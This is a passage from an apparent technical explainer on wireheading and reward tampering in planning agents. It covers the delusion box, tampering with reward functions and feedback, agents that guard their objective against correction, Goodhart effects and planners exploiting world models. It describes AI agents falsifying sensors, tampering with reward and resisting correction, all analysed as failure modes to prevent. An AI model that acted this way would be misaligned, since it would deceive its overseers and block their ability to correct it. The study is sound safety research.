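The goal-seeking agent is the most like an explicit planner. It has a written objective and receives no reward from outside, but it still falsifies its own observations because its objective depends on them. The goal-image cost in V-JEPA 2 also depends on camera images, so in principle a plan that held a print of the goal image in front of the camera could score almost perfectly.

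### Scoring the modelled world

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its objective and learns about it from experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent assigns probabilities to many possible objectives and updates them using its history of observations and actions. It then picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

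where $h$ is a possible future history and $U$ is a possible objective. A history includes what the agent did as well as what it saw, so an objective can give a low score to a history in which the agent programmed its own observations, however good those observations look.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing the score from the agent's world model. The agent first learns the model from its history. It then matches a description supplied by the designers, such as "John Smith is healthy", to a variable in the model. The objective scores that variable, averaged over whatever the agent is still unsure about:

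$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $q$ is the learned world model and $z$ is a possible state of it.

In Hibbard's first example, three true-or-false variables follow a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but this would not change the third variable, so the agent would gain nothing and would lose the observations it needs to recover from disruptions.

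In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see directly. The variable takes a new random value every four steps, so the agent can be right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it blinds itself, the average falls to 0.5.

The loss of information matters only when the world is unpredictable. An agent that has already learned a deterministic world would neither lose nor gain by using the box. Hibbard also proved that an agent of this general kind never rewrites its own objective if it changes its program only when the change is a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges every change by its present objective, and switching to one that rewards delusion would lead to worse results by that standard.

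In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this to his own reasons for avoiding methamphetamine. He values his health and family now, and he predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

The two examples do not prove that planning with an explicit objective prevents wireheading in general. The designers' description might not match anything in the learned model, which is the problem of finding a concept in a latent state. The agent also needs an accurate world model, although Hibbard argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, such as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

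### Objectives over states that still favour delusion

A state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to construct an objective that scores states and still favours wireheading. They split each state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, such as the position on a chessboard, and a function $d$ that describes what the sensors do to the reward on its way to the agent. Working sensors leave it unchanged. Their objective is

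$$u(s) = d\big(u'(\check s)\big),$$

where $u'$ gives 1 for a won position and −1 for a lost one. The agent gets the highest score in any state where $d$ always returns 1, whatever is on the board. The objective takes a state as input, but what it measures is the sensor's report.

If an objective depends only on the inner state, its value does not depend on the sensors, so the agent has no reason to alter them. Everitt and Hutter offered this as a formal version of Hibbard's argument. Hibbard replied privately that his model-based objectives were different in spirit from objectives restricted to an inner state. Everitt and Hutter answered that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both.

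Either way, the designers have to choose the right variable. "John Smith is healthy" and "John Smith's chart shows good results" could each match a variable in a learned world model, but only the second, used as the objective, gives the agent a reason to falsify the chart. A trained reward head, like the one in Dreamer 4, is at particular risk of measuring the wrong thing. If the recorded rewards include high readings from a broken sensor, the head learns to give high scores to situations where the sensor is broken.

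Agents that learn their objective, as Dewey proposed, can also tamper with the evidence they learn from. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess agent that assigns a probability of 2/3 to the objective "losing scores −1" and 1/3 to "losing scores 1". Both objectives score a neutral position 0. The agent can lose on purpose and force its reward sensor to read 1. Only the second objective fits a reading of 1 after a loss, so the agent would then be certain that losing was the goal. It therefore expects a score of 1 from losing and tampering, and 0 from staying neutral.

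Everitt and Hutter's remedy restricts the agent's actions. The agent may take an action only if, for every outcome the action might lead to, the predicted chance of each reward reading matches the chance implied by the agent's current beliefs about its objective. Those beliefs imply a 1/3 chance of reading 1 after a loss. The tampering plan makes that reading certain, so the rule excludes the plan. Losing without tampering is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the agent stays neutral. The designers have to make the agent's predictions of reward readings agree with its beliefs about its objective whenever the sensors work, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to do that reliably.

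### What an agent can tamper with

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted these cases by the part of the process that the agent interferes with:

- **The reward function.** The agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the program's output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
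- **The feedback that trains the reward function.** An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write an update of its own that always gives the maximum reward.
- **The inputs to the reward function.** A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The delusion box also belongs here.

Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a form of tampering with the reward function. They don't count cases where an agent scores well on a badly written objective without interfering with anything.

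Sharing sensors between an agent and its reward function gives some protection against input tampering. If a robot and its reward function use the same camera, covering the lens also blinds the robot, which may need to see. If the reward function has its own camera, the robot can cover that one and still see where it is going.

### Planning with the current objective

An agent that maximizes observed reward scores each future state with whatever reward function will be running by then. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in place at time $t$, an agent planning at time $k$ maximizes

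$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

Replacing the reward function with one that always returns the maximum would raise this sum. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a solution in 2007 while designing agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent uses its present reward function to score every future state:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

A replacement objective installed tomorrow no longer adds to the score of a plan made today, but it could still change what the agent does tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can plan for such a change. Some agents predict that their later actions will serve the new objective. They have a reason to protect the present one, because a later self with a different objective would work against it. Other agents plan as though the present objective will govern all their later actions, so they have no reason to cause or prevent changes to it.

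A small grid world illustrates this. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks over the user's square, the mistake is corrected. Two other squares flip the sign of a reward when the agent walks over them, one for rocks and one for diamonds.

| Agent | What it does |
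|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current objective and guards it | Avoids the user and the two switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current objective and ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, receives the correction, and collects diamonds |

The agent that guards its objective never wireheads, but it also never lets anyone correct it. The agent that ignores changes to its objective doesn't protect it from accidents, and it can waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then removing them after a correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on whether designers care more about preventing accidental changes or about being able to make deliberate ones.

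Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, people read the agent's code to decide whether to cooperate with it. The agent might then change its objective to win their cooperation.

The cross-entropy planners described earlier ignore future changes to their objective because they score each action sequence with one fixed cost, as though they would carry out the whole sequence, even when they will replan after the first step. Adding a critic could bring back the incentive to guard the objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest that agents that learn values from the actions they take may tend to guard their objective, while agents that learn values from the best available actions may tend to ignore changes to it. A critic that learns from the actions taken could learn that plans score worse on the current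 objective after someone changes it.

An agent that ignores future changes can't prepare for them. One alternative treats the intended objective as a fixed unknown and people's feedback as evidence about it. On the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. It has no reason to distort the evidence, but the researchers warn that it might forcefully interrogate people to get more. Designers also have to specify how feedback relates to the intended objective, and a formula that assumes people act sensibly may not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted.

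Alternatively, the agent could pursue the objective it would have received if it had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It would then gain nothing by changing its actual reward function, but it may also disregard a genuine correction that people would not have made if it had followed that policy.

### Five diamonds or a reading of 100

Suppose the vault robot's honest plan delivers 5 diamonds. A tampering plan delivers none but produces a reading of 100. The robot could get that reading by replacing the program that counts diamonds, or by fixing a picture of 100 diamonds in front of the camera that the program uses. Three agents would score the plans as follows:

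| What the agent maximizes | Honest plan | Replace the program | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Its present function, applied to predicted observations | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Its present function, applied to predicted states | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the top row would either replace the program or cover the camera. The agent in the middle row gains nothing by replacing the program, because it judges that plan with the old program, which would count no diamonds in the predicted camera image. But the old program would count 100 diamonds in the picture, so this agent covers the camera. Only the agent in the bottom row prefers the honest plan to both kinds of tampering. For this to hold, its objective has to count the diamonds in the predicted vault. If the agent predicted the counter's reading instead, its row would be the same as the top one.

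The zero in the bottom right corner also depends on the world model, which has to represent the empty vault while the camera shows a full one. Everitt and colleagues examined this using a version of the grid in which an agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. Adding a fifth picture makes all the pictures fall off, so the real diamonds can come back into view, and a model trained to predict observations will predict better if it keeps track of them. If the real diamonds could never come back into view, tracking them would not improve its predictions.

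If an agent guards its objective, scoring predicted states also gives it a reason to protect its world model. A fixed objective can score latent states incorrectly after the world model changes, so the agent may resist such changes, including further training. An agent that ignores future changes has no such incentive.

### When the agent learns its goal from rewards

The agent in the bottom row needs to get its objective from somewhere. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealized agent that learns its goal from observations. If people send it a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has received fits the hypothesis that receiving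 rewards is the goal.

Suppose the vault robot gives probability $p$ to "the goal is a high reading" and $1-p$ to "the goal is diamonds in the vault". The honest plan is worth 5 under both hypotheses. Tampering is worth 100 under the first and 0 under the second, so its expected value is $100p$. The robot therefore tampers whenever $p$ is above 5%, even if it is 90% sure that the goal is diamonds in the vault.

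More experience with a working counter doesn't favour either hypothesis, because both predict the same readings. If the robot ever tampers with the counter, it sees a reading of 100 beside an empty vault, which is evidence against the diamond hypothesis.

An explicit planner loses much of its apparent protection against wireheading if training has fitted its objective to rewards. Even if its search, world model and objective are distinct, and the objective scores predicted states, it may be scoring the state of the reward counter. This is less of a concern when people write the objective by hand, or train a probe to recognize diamonds in images they have labelled themselves. With a probe, they still have to make sure it detects diamonds and not pictures of diamonds.

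In an article for The Decoder, the three researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their argument rests on several assumptions about an idealized agent. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the objection that trained systems may not optimize reward. This objection is reasonable for a policy, because training can reinforce useful habits without giving the policy any goal that involves reward. It provides little reassurance about a planner explicitly designed to search for the highest predicted reward.

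### Pessimistic agents

When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, an agent can choose a plan that is acceptable under both. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that does this with world models, each of which predicts rewards as well as observations. The agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

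$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models the agent kept, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward it expects from policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is right.

Suppose the vault robot assigns 60% probability to the model in which reward depends on the reading and 40% to the one in which reward depends on the diamonds. With $\beta$ at 0.95, it keeps both models. The worst case is 5 for the honest plan and 0 for tampering, so the robot fetches diamonds. If the probabilities were 97% and 3%, the first model alone would cover more than 95%, so the robot would drop the diamond model and tamper. To prevent this, its designers would have to raise $\beta$ to at least 0.97.

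An agent this cautious might never try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, who chooses the next action. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent becomes more likely to defer as the mentor's expected reward rises above the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero.

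They also proved that designers can choose a set of world models and a value of $\beta$ that make it arbitrarily unlikely that the agent will be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designers don't need to be able to define the event precisely. If the theorem covers tampering, a robot that has never tampered with its counter would therefore probably never start.

The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it no longer rules out tampering once the mentor has tampered. It also assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. The exact calculation is intractable, although practical approximations might keep some of the benefit. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Two years later, Cohen and colleagues listed risk aversion among several possible remedies for wireheading, and had concerns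 about all of them.

### Evidence from experiments

Experiments support the claim that control over a reward creates an incentive to falsify it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained language models using the models' own grades as the reward. On a summarization task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The models had no separate world model or planner, so the study did not test whether planning with an explicit objective prevents wireheading.

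Everitt and Hutter tested their restriction on actions in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The agents knew which state each action led to, so the test involved no learned world model.

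Everitt and colleagues based their conclusions about guarding and ignoring objectives on diagrams of cause and effect, and left it to later work to build practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. The 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues comes closer to such a test. The standard reinforcement learner tampered with its reward there, while the ReQueST planner did the intended task. But the people who judged the clips could see the blocks that controlled the reward and had marked those blocks as hazards. The experiment doesn't show what the planner would have done if it had found a way to tamper that looked harmless on camera.

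## What happens when a planner searches hard against a learned objective?

A planner can get an undeserved high score without interfering with anything, because a learned objective overrates some plans and a planner that picks the highest score tends to pick one of them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that even when estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, someone who takes them at face value and chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of it.

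The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three options are each worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. The average gap between expected and actual value grows to 1.54 with 10 such options and 3.24 with 1,000.

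According to a statistics blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler proposed hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and noisier ones further. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction lowers the estimate for the top option but doesn't change which option comes first. It improves the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others and the person choosing knows which.

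In the example, disappointment does no harm because the options are equally good. Goodhart's law describes a worse outcome, in which a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes it. Suppose 90% of the plans a delivery robot considers are ordinary routes worth 10 points, and the rest are odd plans worth 0, such as sliding the parcel down the stairs. The robot's learned scorer was trained on many ordinary routes, so its errors on them have a spread of 1, but its errors on odd plans have a spread of 6. If the planner considers 10 plans, it picks an odd one about 3% of the time, and its choice is worth 9.7 points on average. If it considers 1,000, the highest-scoring odd plan beats the highest-scoring ordinary route about 75% of the time, and the average worth of its choice falls to 2.5. Meanwhile the winning score rises from under 12 to over 15, so the longer search looks like an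 improvement to anyone watching only the scores.

### Goodhart in a robot planner

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. Two of their five main tasks involve running, one with a two-legged body (HalfCheetah) and one with a one-legged body (Hopper). In the other three, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window.

For each task they trained a learned scorer on pairs of clips, using the model of human comparisons described earlier. The labels came from three sources:

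- For the running tasks, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs. Their choices matched the true ranking 73% of the time on HalfCheetah and 64% on Hopper.
- For the arm tasks, a program made up to 2,000 comparisons with deliberate noise, and matched the true ranking 86% to 88% of the time.
- Bakshi and Bose also compared some drawer and plate clips themselves, without knowing which had the higher return. On the first 300 drawer pairs, the labeller answered "can't tell" for 18% and was right on 97.6% of the others.

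The planner starts from a *cloned policy*, which has learned to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step it draws 256 sequences of 20 actions by adding noise to the cloned policy's plan. It uses the simulator itself to predict where each sequence leads, so the world model is perfect and the learned scorer is the only learned part of the planner's evaluation. A plan with a score of $\hat J_i$ gets a weight proportional to

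$$e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}.$$

The planner averages the plans using these weights, executes the first action of the average, and starts again. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how hard it searches. At a temperature of 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores 1 point higher than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At 0.01, which they call hard search, practically all the weight goes to the top plan.

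They compared the learned scorer with two controls. One runs the cloned policy without search, and the other plans with the true reward (a *perfect scorer*). The table shows true returns, with the number of successful runs where success is defined.

| | HalfCheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
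| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |

Hard search did worse than both gentle search and no search with every learned scorer in the table. The largest loss was on the drawer task with human labels, where true return fell by 76%, from 898 to 216. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle, so the drawer never opened.

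Search with the perfect scorer beat the cloned policy on every task except Hopper, so search is not harmful in itself. On Hopper, gentle search with the perfect scorer helped (575 points), but hard search made the robot fall over too late for the 20-step rollouts to predict it.

Search with a learned scorer also helped when the arm had to open a window. The cloned planner's return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of how many labels the scorer had. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan did little damage on this task, and the scorer more than made up for it.

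More labels do not reliably make hard search safe. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search became safe on the drawer task and scored 948, but it scored only 319 on the plate task.

Other search methods also exploited the learned scorers. Bakshi and Bose tried an optimistic version of the cross-entropy method, which adds a bonus where several scorers disagree. It was the strongest planner with the perfect scorer but the worst with learned scorers on the arm, where it scored 68 on the plate and never succeeded. Performance still collapsed without the bonus. They also tested *best-of-N*, which scores several candidate actions and executes the one with the highest score. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic pairs, choosing among 16 candidates gave worse results than executing a single noisy action.

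### How much a planner can lose

Bakshi and Bose also proved a limit on the damage at a single decision. It compares two gains over picking one of the $N$ plans at random. The predicted gain $\hat\Delta$ is how much better the planner's choice scores, and the true gain $\Delta$ is how much better it really is. They satisfy

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-1)^2}.$$

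Here $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the scorer's error across the plans. An error that raises every score equally doesn't add to $\sigma_e$, and it doesn't change the planner's choices. The number $w_i$ is plan $i$'s weight as a multiple of an equal share, and $s$ measures how far the search has moved the weights from equal shares. If the planner divides all the weight equally among its $k$ best plans, $s=\sqrt{N/k-1}$.

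Suppose 256 plans have scores that follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and errors with a spread of 0.5.

| Plans that share the weight | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Best 16 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Best 1 | 3.3 | 8.0 | −4.7 |

For the single best plan, $s$ is $\sqrt{255}$, or about 16, so the error could be as large as 8.0. The predicted gain is 3.3, using the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which slightly overestimates it. The planner's choice could therefore be 4.7 worse than a random plan. If the planner instead shares the weight among the best 64 plans, the predicted gain is smaller, but some of it is guaranteed.

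The worst case requires nearly all of the scorer's error to fall on the winning plan. If the errors were independent of the plans' true values and followed a bell curve, the winner would be overrated by only about 0.8 and would still be about 2.5 better than average. The worst-case bound matters because designers often know little about where a scorer's errors lie, and a robot that replans at every step makes many choices. Across 2,042 recorded states, hard search gained more on average than a cautious rule in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations.

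Drawing more plans weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 plans, the best plan's predicted gain rises only to 4.3, while the largest possible error rises to 50.

If the errors have at least as large a spread as the scores, no weighting guarantees a gain, and the safest choice is not to search. Otherwise, the best guarantee comes from giving no weight to plans that score below a cutoff and giving each plan above it weight in proportion to how far it scores above the cutoff. The temperature of this rule should satisfy $\lambda s=\sigma_e$. The theorem covers only the choice among plans, so using the rule would not stop the hopper from falling after its rollouts end.

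### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Developers usually test a learned scorer on comparisons held out of its training. In the settings where hard search did damage, the scorers got 75% to 97% of these right. The scorer trained on human labels for the drawer task was the most accurate, yet the planner never opened the drawer when using it.

Held-out comparisons come from the same recordings as the training data, so they may not show how well a scorer ranks the planner's own 256 proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper scorer's correlation was only 0.08 for single steps in the recorded data, but 0.66 for the proposals. Hard search also took the robot to new states, where the scorer ranked proposals even less accurately in every exploited setting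 except HalfCheetah.

The human labeller also could not tell the two options apart in 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, and the 97.6% accuracy excludes those pairs. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 answers with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs from this corrected set gave the same result, but when they instead dropped the 55 that the labeller couldn't judge, the drawer never opened. The planner's proposals are variations on one plan, so choosing among them depends on close comparisons, which people find hardest.

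Watching the scores during operation would not always reveal the problem either. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate of the episode rose as true return fell. Bakshi and Bose think the planner had found states that the scorer overrates, and in one recorded episode the arm stopped in a corner that the training data never reached. On the plate task, and with human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. They attribute this to the planner repeatedly choosing plans that looked good at first, then abandoning them when it replanned.

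### Comparing the fixes

A common remedy is to train several scorers and penalize plans on which they disagree. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers and used their average minus one standard deviation. Under hard search, this raised the drawer's return from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. With human labels it opened in 1 of 10, and on the plate the return was no better than with one scorer. Scorers trained on the same labels share many mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

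Calibrated search instead measures the error on the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks 100 pairs of proposals, and the designer finds the share $c$ that the scorer orders the same way. An estimate of the correlation between scores and true returns is

$$\hat\rho=\sin\left(\pi\left(c-\tfrac12\right)\right).$$

If the scorer agrees on 75 pairs, $\hat\rho$ is 0.71, and the rule assumes that the errors have 0.71 times the spread of the scores. The planner then searches only as hard as the theorem allows. If the scorer agrees on 50 pairs or fewer, the planner doesn't search.

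With pairs ranked by true return, calibrated search succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the three arm settings in the table of returns. But on the drawer and plate it averaged only 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return, so the robot would have done better there without a planner. With the human-label scorer, the rule always turned search off. On the window, searching harder than the rule allowed would have helped.

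A real robot would need a person to rank the pairs, and it matters who does it. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the author who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the calibration pairs, and in all 10 when the other author ranked them. Someone who shares the scorer's mistakes can't detect them, but ties were also part of the problem, because both people called about 70% of the pairs ties. After correcting for the ties, the drawer opened in all 10 runs with the first author's rankings too.

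Labelling the planner's own plans helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 recorded pairs, ran the planner with it, and labelled 250 new pairs from the resulting plans. With these labels added, hard search scored 834 on the drawer task, compared with 504 when all 500 pairs were recorded ones. Adding the five-scorer penalty raised the score to 975, with success in all 10 runs. This beat the cloned policy and roughly matched the result from 2,000 recorded pairs. However, a program supplied the new labels, and people may find the planner's plans harder to compare.

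All of these experiments used simulated robots and small networks, and most results average only 10 runs. Harder search also lowered true return on HalfCheetah and the drawer task when the planner used a learned world model, which adds its own errors, instead of the perfect simulator. A scorer that used camera images had almost the same held-out accuracy as the original scorer, but the planner opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs when it searched hard with it.

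### Quantilizers

Sharing the weight equally among the best plans resembles an older design by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for agents whose objective leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the design. Her example is an agent whose objective counts the money it makes on the stock market but not whether it causes a crash.

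Taylor's *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution, a source of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as a model of what human traders do. The agent ranks these plans by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q$ at 1%, it acts like a human trader on a day in their top 1%, as judged by the objective.

No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $c$ is any harm that is never negative, its expected size therefore satisfies

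$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le \frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Suppose one human trade in a million would cause a crash. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, even if its objective ranks those trades highest. An agent that maximizes the same objective might cause a crash every time. *When to use quantilization* explains a further result of Taylor's, that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score possible when designers limit how much more likely any plan can become.

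The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If the traders in that distribution never make a certain kind of profitable trade, the quantilizer will not discover it, and if they often do harm, the quantilizer may do more. The bound also covers only a single draw. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of three steps, with $q$ at 10%, could make a harmful sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely. Designers can avoid this by drawing the whole sequence at once, but then the agent can't respond to what it observes unless the plan already includes those responses.

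### Should an agent optimize evaluations at all?

In his 2022 post *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Alex Turner argued that making graders harder to fool is the wrong approach. He considered designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. If the actor's goal is the highest possible grade, it has a reason to look for any plan that the grader overrates. Even if people intend the grades to measure how many diamonds a plan produces, the actor pursues diamonds only as a way to get high grades.

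This differs from wireheading because the actor doesn't have to tamper with the grader. Even if the grade were what Albert Einstein would think of the plan, the actor could still look for plans that would mislead him.

Turner illustrates the difference with two children. One wants to do things his mother would evaluate as working hard. As he gets smarter, he finds more ways to impress his model of her without working. The other values working hard. He also predicts the results of his plans and compares them, but if he notices that a plan only looks like hard work, he has no reason to choose it. He can still make mistakes, such as asking a friend to perform brain surgery to improve his concentration, but he isn't looking for plans that fool him.

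Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He recommended abandoning both designs that motivate an agent to get high grades and searches over all possible plans for the one with the highest score. He made exceptions for agents with very few possible actions and for objectives that list a few approved plans.

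Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that a planner can exploit errors in its evaluator, but doubted that the alternative avoids the problem. People also have to instil the second child's values and could get them slightly wrong. The child might value challenging work and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Considering only two or three plans is not automatically safer either, because something has to select them from all the others.

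Turner replied that the two cases are not equally fragile. He argued that even if designers get the actor they wanted and a grader that truly cares about diamonds, the actor still tries to fool the grader. An agent that truly values diamonds makes diamonds, and he thought its values could be somewhat imperfect without disaster. Shah answered that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. He suggested letting the grader see how the actor produced a plan, keeping plans close to ones people have already tried, and rejecting plans that make the actor much more capable without improving the grader.

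A later commenter separated two claims that the post seemed to combine. The first is that an agent lists plans and grades them, as every explicit planner does. The second is that the agent's world model represents the grader, and that the agent aims for the outcome in which the grader gives a high grade. Only an agent that fits the second claim is trying to fool the grader.

Bakshi and Bose's planner was of the first kind, since its simulator contained a robot and a drawer but no scorer. It still exploited the scorer's errors, so an agent can exploit such errors without wanting high grades for their own sake. Their results also partly support Shah's reply, because better labels made hard search safe on the drawer task. The cloned policy succeeded without optimizing any evaluation, but it had learned from scripted demonstrations of how to open the drawer. Turner worried most about tasks that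 people can't plan themselves, which would have no demonstrations to clone.

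## What happens when a planner searches hard through an imperfect world model?

Suppose a delivery robot's objective correctly penalizes breaking a vase, and its world model correctly predicts that almost any collision will break it. The model's one mistake is to predict that the vase will slide aside unharmed if the robot reverses into it at a certain angle. That plan has a predicted penalty of 12, compared with 20 for the detour around the vase, but its true penalty is 42. A planner that considers thousands of plans may well find this one, and will then choose it because it has the lowest predicted penalty.

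When a planner exploits errors in its world model's predictions, researchers call it *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) describes this as the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with a learned world model. It can happen even when the objective is right. Bakshi and Bose's planner, by contrast, exploited errors in its scorer while a perfect simulator made the predictions.

### Longer searches, worse plans

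In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on three world models that other researchers had released: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The planners search for actions whose predicted end state is closest to the latent state of a goal image. In the main tests, a plan has 25 actions, the model predicts one latent state for every five actions, and the planner uses the cross-entropy method with 30 rounds of 300 candidate plans.

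Benchmarks usually report whether an agent that keeps replanning eventually succeeds. Tian and colleagues instead executed the planner's current plan after every round, always from the same starting point in a simulator. They compared the plan's predicted cost with its true cost, calculated by applying the same formula to the image the simulator reached. Any gap between the two therefore comes from the world model.

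On Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success with DINO-WM peaked at 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after round 11. Doubling the search to 60 rounds reduced success to 28%.

The researchers call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but the plan fails when the agent carries it out. The name comes from adversarial examples, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% confidence. To calculate a planner's *adversarial rate*, the researchers take the problems it solved in at least one round and find the share where its final plan fails. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 122 problems in at least one round, and its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

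Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%. These seven included all three world models and both planners (the cross-entropy method and MPPI, the weighted averaging that Bakshi and Bose used). The other six had rates of at most 8%, and DINO-WM lost no solved problems on two of its tasks. Long searches are not always harmful, so designers have to test each combination.

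The failures on Wall came from a mismatch in the training recordings, where the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Prediction error on held-out recordings, the usual test, looked normal. When the researchers trained the model further on corrected positions, success rose to 82% and the adversarial rate fell to 5%.

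### Why the model's own predictions gave no warning

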